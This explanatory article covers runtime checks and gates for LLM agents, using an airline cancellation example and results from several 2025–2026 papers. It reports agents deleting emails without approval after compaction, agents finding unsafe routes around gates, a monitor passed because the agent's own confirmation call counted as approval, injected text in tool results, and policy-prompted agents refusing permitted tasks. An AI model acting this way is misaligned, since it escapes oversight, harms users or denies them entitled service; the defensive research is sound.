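# Monitoring AI agents whose state lies in conversation or reasoning

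## What a runtime check reads and where an agent's state is kept

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained to produce text) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to cancel bookings, issue refunds and write code. Companies usually give the model their rules as written instructions at the start of a session, but nothing forces the model to follow them. A runtime check is separate software that tests the agent's behaviour against a rule while the session is running.

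A runtime check needs to know the agent's state, meaning the facts about the task, the user and past actions that the next action or a rule depends on. Some of this state is structured, which means it is stored in named fields of a known type. A booking time in a database row is structured, so code can read it and compare it with the current time. The rest is implicit and exists only in the text of the conversation or in the model's reasoning. A customer's agreement is usually implicit, so a person or program has to interpret the customer's words before applying a rule that depends on it.

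### The agent loop and the trace

An agent works in a loop. When the user sends a message, the model first writes some reasoning, which the user often does not see. It then either replies or proposes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads on its next pass.

The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one session. Systems differ in how much they record. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) models a session as a chain of states joined by actions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) includes a thought in its description of every step, but the trace it checks holds only the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. That is enough to check a rule such as "search before answering", but not a rule about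 what a customer said, because the trace omits messages to and from the user as well as the agent's thoughts.

### An airline agent with two rules

Consider an agent that handles cancellations for an airline under two rules.

- **Rule A:** cancel only if the customer made the booking less than 24 hours ago.
- **Rule B:** cancel only after describing the change and getting the customer's explicit yes.

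Both rules come from a policy widely used in research, which first appeared in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in *τ²-Bench*. Rule A simplifies the full policy, which also allows a cancellation if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason. Rule B is close to the original, which requires explicit confirmation before any change to the booking database. The policy also includes a warning to the agent that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so an improper call goes through.

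Suppose a session takes place at 15:00 on 15 May. The agent opens with a greeting. In the second message the customer gives her user ID and asks to cancel reservation K7QX2M. The agent looks the reservation up and asks for her reason. Her plans have changed, she writes in the fourth message, and could the refund go to a gift card, since that would be quicker? The agent answers that it would cancel both flights and refund $412 to her original credit card, and asks whether to go ahead. The sixth message is her reply: "fine, whatever works". The agent then makes this call:

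```
cancel_reservation(reservation_id="K7QX2M")
```

She may have agreed to the cancellation, or she may have conceded only the point about the gift card and expect one more question before anything happens. Sikaroudi (2026) encountered a similar ambiguity in *Concordat*, a software library that enforces a rule like B, when a simulated customer wrote "go ahead" without a "yes".

### Predicates and the state dictionary

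A check usually takes the form of a predicate, a test on the state that returns true or false. The surrounding program hands the predicate a state dictionary, which is a set of named fields and their values at that step. For the cancellation above it could look like this in the programming language Python, where `None` marks a value that nobody has supplied:

```python
state = {
    "now":              datetime(2026, 5, 15, 15, 0),
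    "created_at":       datetime(2026, 5, 14, 18, 20),
    "change_described": None,
    "customer_agreed":  None,
}

def rule_a(state):
    return state["now"] - state["created_at"] < timedelta(hours=24)

def rule_b(state):
    return (state["change_described"] is True
            and state["customer_agreed"] is True)
```

Rule A is true because the booking is 20 hours and 40 minutes old. The call contains only a reservation number, so the program has to fetch the booking time from the reservation record, which is a routine query. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also read the relevant database records before a tool call changes anything, then allow the call or reject it with a reason, without consulting a model. In a case close to Rule A, the check in *LedgerAgent* (2026) blocked the cancellation of a basic economy ticket after reading that the booking was more than 24 hours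 old, that the customer had no insurance and that the airline had not cancelled the flight. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks, and each rule pairs one predicate from a fixed list with the tools it guards. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`, attached to the tool that changes flights.

The function for Rule B is almost as short as the one for Rule A, but two of its fields are empty, and nothing in the tool call can fill them. The call would be identical whether the customer had written "yes, please cancel it" or "no, wait". As written, `rule_b` returns false whenever a value is missing, so it would block this cancellation whatever she meant.

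Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) state this limit as a small theorem in *PolicyGuard*. If the same call can follow two different histories, and is proper after one but improper after the other, a check that reads only the call must give the same result both times and is wrong at least once. For a check that outputs a probability and is scored by squared error, they show that the extra error equals the average variance, across histories that end in the same call, of the true chance that the call is proper. If half of all such cancellation calls follow a clear yes and half do not, a call-only check does best by always outputting 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.25, while a perfect reader of the conversation would score zero. More computation on the call does not help, because the call does not contain the missing information. The theorem does not show that a real model reading the conversation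 comes near zero.

Designers of checks already separate rules that code can check from rules that need a language model as judge. *PROBE* (2026) describes a flight-booking environment with 20 policies. Plain code checks 16 of them, and a language model judges the other four, including the one on explicit confirmation.

### Rules about order and time

Rule B is a temporal rule, meaning that it governs the order or timing of events. The description must come first, then a yes, then the cancellation. Many workplace rules similarly forbid one event until another has happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives the example that authentication must precede access to data. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), mentions a shop that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. Other temporal rules require an event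 to happen eventually. For example, a company that receives a valid invoice must eventually pay it, and it complies whether it pays the next day or months later. Rule A also mentions time, but checking it only requires comparing two clock readings at one moment, with no memory of the order of events.

To check a temporal rule, a designer first breaks it into propositions, which are named statements that are true or false at a given step, such as "the agent has described this cancellation" and "the customer agreed". Once the propositions have values, tracking their order is mechanical. In the airline session, Rule B stays undecided through all six messages because the agent has not yet tried to cancel anything. When the agent makes the tool call, the verdict depends only on whether "the customer agreed" became true at the sixth message.

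Alamdari and colleagues use the term labelling function for whatever maps a stretch of the trace to the propositions true at that step. They note that traditional software monitoring assumes every proposition is fully observable, whereas a model's output may give only a partial view of it. Their proof that the monitor's final verdicts are correct assumes that the labelling function makes no mistakes, which is a strong assumption when the function has to interpret a reply as vague as "fine, whatever works".

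The designer also has to decide how long a proposition stays true. A user who agrees to cancel one reservation has not agreed to cancel another. *NOMOS* strictly limits each confirmation to one attempt, so the agent must get new approval before retrying a failed change.

### Monitoring and enforcement

A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether a rule is kept, broken or undecided. Enforcement goes further and blocks or changes an action that would break a rule before the action takes effect, usually at a gate, the point just before a tool call runs. If the airline only monitored the agent, it would learn that the agent had cancelled K7QX2M without a clear yes, and staff might have to rebook the flights. A gate would stop the call from running, and the agent would have to ask the customer again.

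Elkoussy and Perez use the same rules to score finished traces and to check calls live. For the live check, they add the proposed call to the trace so far and let the call execute only if no enforceable rule is definitely broken. This check can't enforce rules that require something to happen eventually. If the airline required the agent to tell every customer the refund amount after a cancellation, no single call would break that rule, and the verdict would have to wait until the session ended.

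Enforcement also changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked improper calls with a warning but allowed a call if the agent repeated it, five of seven models followed their procedures more closely than with no gate. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four of the seven, because the agents lost the chance to recover. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which the gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without a breach, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication of this single study, but it suggests that the number of blocked calls is a poor measure of whether a gate works.

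### Four places where a fact can be

Barres and colleagues divide a session's state into the databases and the history of everything the agent and the user did or wrote. For a runtime check, it helps to split the history further, because code can read only some parts of it.

| Place | Who writes it | Can code read it directly? | What happens when the program summarises or cuts a long history? |
|---|---|---|---|
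| Environment (databases, files) | Tools, at the request of the agent, the user or staff | Yes, with a query | It survives, and the agent or the check can read it again |
| Tool-call log | The program that runs the loop | Yes, for names, arguments and structured results | The model may lose old results; a separate copy of the log survives |
| Conversation text | The user and the model | Only as a string of characters; the meaning needs interpretation | It survives only as far as the summary repeats it |
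| Model's reasoning | The model | Only as a string, and only if the model's provider returns it | Some programs delete it before they summarise |

A fact can be stored in a database that the check cannot access. In the telecom part of *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer has a phone with its own settings, and the agent learns whether airplane mode is on only when the customer reports it. A fact can also appear in two places, one more authoritative than the other. If a customer writes that she booked this morning, the conversation contains a booking time, but the authoritative one is in the reservation record. For this reason, Kang and colleagues instruct the model that checks their agent to trust values from tool results over values that users claim.

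An agent's context in effect serves as its state, according to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026). The context is the text that the model reads before each action, and it has a maximum length. When the context nears that length, most agent programs have a model summarize it, then continue from the summary alone. This is called compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what compaction loses on long programming and research tasks. Work saved to files survived because the agent could reopen them, but rules that existed only in the context were often lost. In a task with three rules against cheating, on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The researchers also tried gentler and harsher cuts, including one that blanks out old tool results but keeps the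 tool's name and arguments. Another deletes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary. This lowered GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark of replicating research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt two other models. The evidence is thin, with three papers and two runs of each, but it suggests that some models keep necessary facts only in their reasoning.

Losing an instruction during compaction can directly change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In their wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Most of those tests used instructions planted in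 long, artificially assembled histories, which may exaggerate the loss. However, the best method still kept only 28.6% of constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software problems.

Neither study counted consents, but a customer's consent is in the same kind of text. A summary with only the statement that the customer wants to cancel K7QX2M would not show whether she had requested the cancellation or agreed to it.

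*Governance Decay* (2026) separates this kind of deletion from neglect, in which a rule is still in the context but the model gives it too little weight as the text grows. Deletion also affects a check that reads the same shortened context as the model. The surrounding program can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the full trace. In one experiment, Salle and colleagues had the program save the complete message history to a file before each summary. The file did not improve the agents' scores, but it would preserve every message for a check to read. In the airline session, it would contain "fine, whatever works" word for word, but no field recording whether the customer had agreed.

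## Checking rules against tool calls and databases

If every fact a rule needs is in a tool argument or a database row, writing the check is ordinary programming. The designer decides which tool calls to check, which fields to read and what to do with a call that would break the rule. Rule A, which allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, is a good first case because the check needs only two timestamps.

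### Writing Rule A in AgentSpec

AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang and colleagues designed, gives each rule three parts. A trigger names the event that starts the check, such as a particular tool call, a change in the environment or the end of the task. One or more predicates then describe the forbidden situation. If all of them are true, the software carries out the enforcement: it ends the run, asks the user to approve the action, runs a predefined action or has the model plan a different one. In the researchers' opening example, the software pauses a bank transfer for the user's approval if the recipient is not a family member. Rule A takes the same form:

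```
rule @cancel_within_24_hours
trigger
    cancel_reservation
check
    !booked_within_24_hours
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The predicate itself is a Python function that receives the user's request and the session so far. In simplified form:

```python
def booked_within_24_hours(user_input, session):
    call = session.proposed_call
    booking = database.get_reservation(call.args["reservation_id"])
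    return clock.now() - booking.created_at < timedelta(hours=24)
```

The function returns true for reservation K7QX2M, so the forbidden situation does not apply and the call goes ahead. If the booking were two days old, `stop` would end the agent's run before the tool changed anything. An airline that wants the agent to explain the refusal could instead use `llm_self_examine`, which tells the model that the call would break a rule and asks it for another action.

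AgentSpec joins predicates with "and", which makes exceptions easy to add. To cover two of the exceptions in the full policy, the designer adds `!is_business_class` and `!airline_cancelled_flight` to the check. The insurance exception is harder because it depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which she gives only in the conversation.

These checks are fast. For agents that write code, evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds, while an average run lasted 25 seconds. In tests on an agent that controls a household robot, hand-written rules stopped every dangerous task in ten categories, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One of the rules compares the target of a pouring action with a list of objects that may get wet, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop.

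Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples given to o1. For the robot, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. A designer who generates rules this way would still need to review each one.

### Testing gates on airline tasks

*Reason Less, Verify More* measures how much checks of this kind help on the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. The booking tools do not enforce the policy, so a forbidden change produces no error message. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

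The researchers placed four gates in front of these tools. Each gate is a Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database. One applies the cancellation rules, which depend on the fare, the booking time, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Another compares a baggage change with the allowance for the customer's cabin and membership level. A third rejects any change to the number of passengers, and the last rejects a change to a record that the agent has not read during the session.

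With the gates in place, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each condition. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes, and the gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the statistical evidence for the gain is weaker.

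In one task, the simulated customer lies about when she booked to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate reads the reservation record, so the customer's lie doesn't affect it. On another task, the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts because it never found an alternative that the policy allowed.

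The researchers then compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the rejection as correct if the solution did not include that call. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main test.

| Gate | Rejected calls | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
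| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it could read the same database as the others. Deterministic code applies a badly written rule just as consistently as a good one, so a designer should measure each gate's precision before relying on it.

The evidence is mixed for the claim in *Reason Less, Verify More* that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the improvement. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. These differences could be noise, because success also moved by 5 points on tasks where no gate rejected anything.

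Gates did not help on eight tasks from the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and much of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected retries. A company that controls its tools' code can put the rules in the tools instead of adding a separate gate.

### Checking the order of calls

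The cancellation gate needs only the proposed call and the current database. A rule about the order of calls also needs a record of earlier calls. Agents often break such rules. Elkoussy and Perez measured this with a compliance score, the weighted share of a procedure's rules that a trace satisfies. For example, a trace that breaks rules worth 2 points out of 10 scores 0.8.

Researchers gave seven models procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, then checked the choice of tools, the arguments, the number of calls and their order. Every model did worst on the overall order, satisfying between 11% and 69% of those rules depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right final answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied only 15% of the rules on overall order, so checking only the answer would have missed most of its violations.

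Some of these violations may be harmless, because models sometimes made calls in parallel that the procedure required in sequence. The tools were also artificial, doing only integer arithmetic, and real agents may behave differently. The gate that blocked improper calls with a warning helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash most, raising its average score from 0.60 to 0.87. It slightly lowered the scores of the two models that had scored highest without it.

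A gate can enforce an order rule with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events occur. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which compiles written rules into automata of this kind. One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check. In words, the formula reads:

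```
(no issue_refund until check_policy) or (never issue_refund)
```

The second half covers sessions that contain neither a check nor a refund. Without it they would break the rule, because "until" in this logic requires the policy check to happen eventually. The automaton needs three states:

| Current state | After `check_policy` | After `issue_refund` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
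| Not checked | Checked | Broken | Not checked |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Before a call runs, the software works out which propositions it would make true and looks up the next state. Here the labelling function only has to compare tool names. If the next state is "Broken", the software rejects the call, restores the previous state and sends the model a message such as "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first". Checking the refund call alone would miss the violation, which depends on whether check_policy was called earlier.

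A count rule, such as "at most two transfers", works in almost the same way. The software keeps the count outside the automaton and passes in only whether the count is still within the limit, so the automaton stays small however high the limit is.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per domain.

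| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent refused many things the policy allowed when the policy was in its prompt, and the second model blocked even more. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Completion of permitted tasks under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because completing them still depends on the agent's ability. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on, so independent replication would be valuable.

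The same automata can score finished sessions. On *τ²-Bench*, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final database in all four attempts for 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When attempts also had to follow every rule, no task had four successes. Most of this drop came from one rule of form, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule is excluded, the share of tasks with four successes and no broken rules rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

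Once the refund automaton reaches "Checked", it allows every later refund, even one that the policy check refused or one for a different order. ContrAgent has predicates for arguments and results, so a designer could write a stricter rule that ties each refund to an approval for the same order. Other systems make such links between calls central to their rule languages.

### Linking calls to each other and to the database

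Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe one such system, Agent-C. In one of their retail examples, the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. The rule requires an earlier lookup by email that succeeded, an order that exists, and a match between the customer found and the owner of the order. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or about some step of a session. Leaving out the tests for a failed lookup and a missing order, the translation amounts to:

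```
for every step t:
    if call(t) is get_order_details(order_id)
    then there is an earlier step s < t where
        call(s) is find_user_id_by_email
        and output(s) = owner(order_id)
```

The variable `order_id` links the rule to the order in the current call, so identifying one customer does not open another customer's orders.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver looks for a continuation of the session that would satisfy every rule. If it finds none, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Agent-C can therefore also handle a rule that an agent must eventually close every file it opens, because it allows the agent to open a file as long as the agent can still close it later.

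The earlier calls do not show who owns an order, so Agent-C has to look it up. The tools' developers supply small functions that read the tools' data without changing it. Agent-C maps each tool to the functions its rules need and runs them whenever the model proposes a call to that tool. One function, `payment_method_same`, compares a refund's destination with the order's payment method. In one benchmark task, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it, but with Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

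The tests used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 17 adversarial tasks that the researchers added in each domain. In the table, conformance is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share in which it also completed the task. Harm is the share of adversarial tasks in which the agent broke the policy and did what the malicious user wanted. Each cell gives the figure without Agent-C, then with it.

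| Model and domain | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
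| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C lets through only calls that comply with the formal rules, so its perfect conformance mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It does not establish that the formal rules cover everything in the written policy. The utility figures are more informative, because a gate that blocked everything would also reach full conformance. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

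Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B, which reached 84% conformance in retail and 79% in airline. They argue that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data behind the tools. However, AgentSpec's predicates are ordinary Python functions and can query a database, as the one for Rule A does. Part of the gap in conformance may therefore come from how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's utility was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's.

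### Conditions for a reliable check

A gate gives the right verdict when its predicate expresses the rule correctly and the fields it reads match the facts they represent. For the fields to match, trusted code must write them, they must have fixed types so that the predicate interprets each value as that code meant it, and the facts must not have changed since. Every consequential action must also pass through the gate, because a right verdict can't prevent harm if the action can bypass the gate.

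In these experiments, the rules often failed before any of the four conditions did. The baggage gate is one example, and ContrAgent's rules for SOPBench are another. Those rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded sessions in which an agent had done something forbidden. When Xiao and colleagues supplied perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded, the most influential fact in those checks, detection rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that no rule in the library covered the violations in the remaining quarter.

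Type errors are easy to make and overlook. Python raises an error if a program subtracts text from a date. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open in that case, meaning they log the error and allow the call. If the airline stored booking times as text, such a gate would stop enforcing Rule A, and only the error log would show it. Mixing up time zones raises no error. If the clock runs on UTC while the reservation holds New York time, which is four hours behind in May, the booking for K7QX2M appears to be 24 hours and 40 minutes old, and the gate wrongly blocks the cancellation.

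Some harmful actions never reach a gate on tool calls. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that hide text in emails or search results to take over an agent. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent or influence its written answer. When a tool runs arbitrary programs, every action goes through the gate, but the argument is a whole program, and a predicate that searches it for dangerous commands can miss one written in an unfamiliar form.

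Elkoussy and Perez warn that a gate that blocks a call in the middle of a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's old flight and the gate then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight.

Facts can go out of date between the check and the action. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which is unrealistic for an airline whose staff and website update the same reservations. The result of checking Rule A can go out of date even if the database doesn't change. If the gate approves the cancellation at 15:00 but the call waits until 18:30 for a manager's approval, the booking will have passed its 24-hour limit by the time the tool runs. Repeating the check immediately before the tool runs, ideally in the same database transaction as the change, solves this problem. None of the results above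 come from a test in which another process changed the records during a session, so they don't show how often this happens.

The condition that trusted code writes the fields is probably the first of the four to fail, because some rules depend on facts that no existing program records, such as the customer's yes in Rule B. For such confirmations, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the user's approval. Agent-C can verify that this call came before the change, but the model decides when to make it. In the airline session, the agent could call `action_confirmed` after reading "fine, whatever works", and the cancellation would pass. For this rule, 100% conformance means that the agent always recorded a confirmation, whether or not the customer had given one.

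## Finding the rules whose facts have no field

Before writing any checks, a designer can find gaps like the one behind Agent-C's `action_confirmed` by going through the policy and asking where each value would come from. This produces a list of rules that code can check now and a list of facts that someone still has to supply.

### Auditing a policy

The designer splits each rule into predicates and lists the values that each predicate compares. For each value, the designer records its source, meaning the program that stores it and whoever decides what that program stores. The designer then marks each value that no trusted code writes. Trusted code is code whose output neither the model nor the user can change merely by claiming something. The airline's booking system and the program that logs tool calls are both examples.

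The table applies this audit to eight rules, most of them for the airline agent.

| Rule | Values from trusted sources | Values that no trusted code writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: cancel only within 24 hours of booking | Booking time (reservation record), current time (server clock) | None |
| Rule B: describe the change and get an explicit yes before cancelling | None | Whether the agent described the change, whether the customer agreed |
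| Refund an order only after a policy check on that order | Earlier calls, arguments and results (tool-call log) | None |
| Refund only to the original payment method | Refund destination (tool argument), payment method (order record) | None |
| After 24 hours, cancel only if insurance covers the customer's reason | Insurance status (reservation record), covered reasons (policy file) | The customer's reason |
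| Transfer money only to a payee whom the user has paid before or has named | Proposed payee (tool argument), past payees (bank records) | Payees the user named in the conversation |
| Keep a professional tone | Text of the reply | How professional the tone is |
| Never recommend a fare because it earns the airline more | Recommended fare (reply), profit on each fare (price database) | The agent's reason for recommending it |

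The model writes the tool arguments, so a rule can't always rely on them. The refund rule can, because the program will send the money to exactly the destination in the argument. An argument that reports a fact about the world has no such guarantee. If the cancellation tool had a `reason` argument, the agent could fill it with "medical", and the insurance rule would appear to have a typed field for every value. The designer should still mark the customer's reason as a gap, because the field would show only what the model wrote.

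Some missing fields matter only in certain cases. If the customer has no insurance, code can refuse the late cancellation regardless of her reason. If the user has paid a payee before, code can allow the transfer without looking at the conversation. Checking the structured values first reduces the number of calls that require interpreting text.

Code can read the whole reply but needs another program to score its tone. The last rule is even harder to check, because the agent's motive may appear only in its reasoning or not at all.

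### Agent Behavioral Contracts and its missing inputs

A rule language can look complete even though another program must supply every marked value. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author preprint from February, proposes giving each agent a formal contract with conditions that must hold at the start, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and steps for recovering from a violation. The agent must never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one if it recovers within a set number of steps.

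Designers write the contract in YAML, a text format for structured data. A library called AgentAssert, now available as a Python package, evaluates the contract and offers 14 operators for comparing values. A rule about tone could look like this in simplified form:

```yaml
soft:
  - name: professional-tone
    check:
      field: output.tone_score
      operator: ">="
      value: 0.7
```

The evaluator compares `output.tone_score` with 0.7, but it does not compute the score. Bhardwaj lists this first among the framework's limitations. A separate program, such as a sentiment classifier, has to produce the score beforehand, and other programs have to supply fields such as `pii_detected`, which records whether a reply contains personal information. For Rule B, a contract could require `customer_agreed` to be true, but the designer would still need a way to fill that field.

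Bhardwaj first tested the engine on AgentContract-Bench, 200 synthetic scenarios whose traces already contained all the field values. The engine found every annotated violation, for a detection score of 1.0. For example, if a trace contained `pii_detected: true`, the engine only had to compare that value with a rule requiring it to be false. Bhardwaj calls this result circular because it does not show whether a real detector would have set the field correctly. The benchmark also shows little about false alarms, since the engine classified only 23 of the 200 scenarios as free of violations.

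Live sessions had no ready-made values, so Bhardwaj used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, a language model asked whether a text satisfies a stated rule. After each turn, the judge received the agent's response and 12 rules for a financial adviser. It returned true or false for each rule, with its confidence and evidence. These results supplied the values that the contract language does not produce itself. To check Rule B, the judge would also have needed to see the customer's yes, which is not in the agent's response.

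Bhardwaj acknowledges that the judge also adds latency and cost, but gives no figure for either. The reported overhead is less than 10 milliseconds per action for 12 rules and less than 25 milliseconds for 100, excluding network time to the model's provider. Bhardwaj puts a typical call to a frontier model at one to three seconds. GPT-4o-mini may be faster, but a designer should still allow for the time and cost of a model call on every turn.

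The reported cost of the main experiment, $3.09, probably excludes the judge, because it covers 2,520 model calls, exactly one for each of the six turns in 420 sessions.

Bhardwaj planned to measure the judge's accuracy on 100 sessions, with 7,200 judgments by a human expert, the judge and a second model. The target was a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper refers readers to Section 8 for the results, but that section contains no agreement figures, and the appendix contains only mathematics. The live results therefore depend on a judge whose accuracy the paper doesn't report.

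This weakens the paper's main finding. Agents that had the contract in their instructions broke soft rules 6.15 times per session on average, compared with 0.10 times for agents without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that were already there. But the same evaluator scored both groups, so it should have found those violations in the agents without the contract too.

GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 violations over six turns with the contract and none without it. The very large effect size implies that nearly every session with the contract had about one violation per turn. The contract may have changed the agent's behaviour, but a pattern this regular could also come from a field that the software filled differently in the two conditions. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

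The August sequel by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, replaces the model judge with deterministic scoring. It tests a different assumption, that agents in a chain fail independently. Across 18,000 tasks for pairs of agents, two copies of the same model both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. The rules are still predicates over a given state and action, so another program still has to fill in the fields. The evaluator also treats each turn separately, so to check Rule B, that program would have to carry the customer's yes forward from the turn in which she gave it.

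### How much recorded sessions reveal

The same gap affects tests on existing records of agent behaviour. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran monitors over recorded sessions from three security benchmarks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. STAC contains 483 attacks that combine individually harmless tool calls and end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains records of agent behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers did not run any agents, so every monitor checked the same behaviour.

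They wrote five general rules, each of which requires approval before a risky type of action. The five types are destroying data, disabling a protection, paying money, sending data outside, and changing a device or setting. In words, the rule on destroying data reads:

```
at every step, for every a:
    if destructive(a), then approved(a) has been true at some point so far
```

A labelling function classified each tool call by keywords in the tool's name. In one STAC session, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The labelling function ignored the first two calls, counted the third as an approval and counted the fourth as a destructive action. The monitor therefore raised no alarm and missed an attack, since every STAC session is one. The agent itself made the call that was counted as an approval, and the tool's name does not establish that any person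 confirmed the deletion.

The table shows how often at least one of the five rules fired on AgentDojo and STAC. The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o with no other defence, and the STAC figure is for the final harmful action.

| Recorded sessions | Attacks detected | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all four domains | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
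| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No benign sessions |

AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so `approved(a)` is false at every step and the rule fires on any risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. The problem is clearest in banking, where agents also move money for honest customers. The benign sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for its overall rate runs from 22% to 38%.

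The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If one session in 100 contained a successful attack and the overall AgentDojo rates applied, about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues judge the rules suitable for choosing sessions for human review but not for blocking actions.

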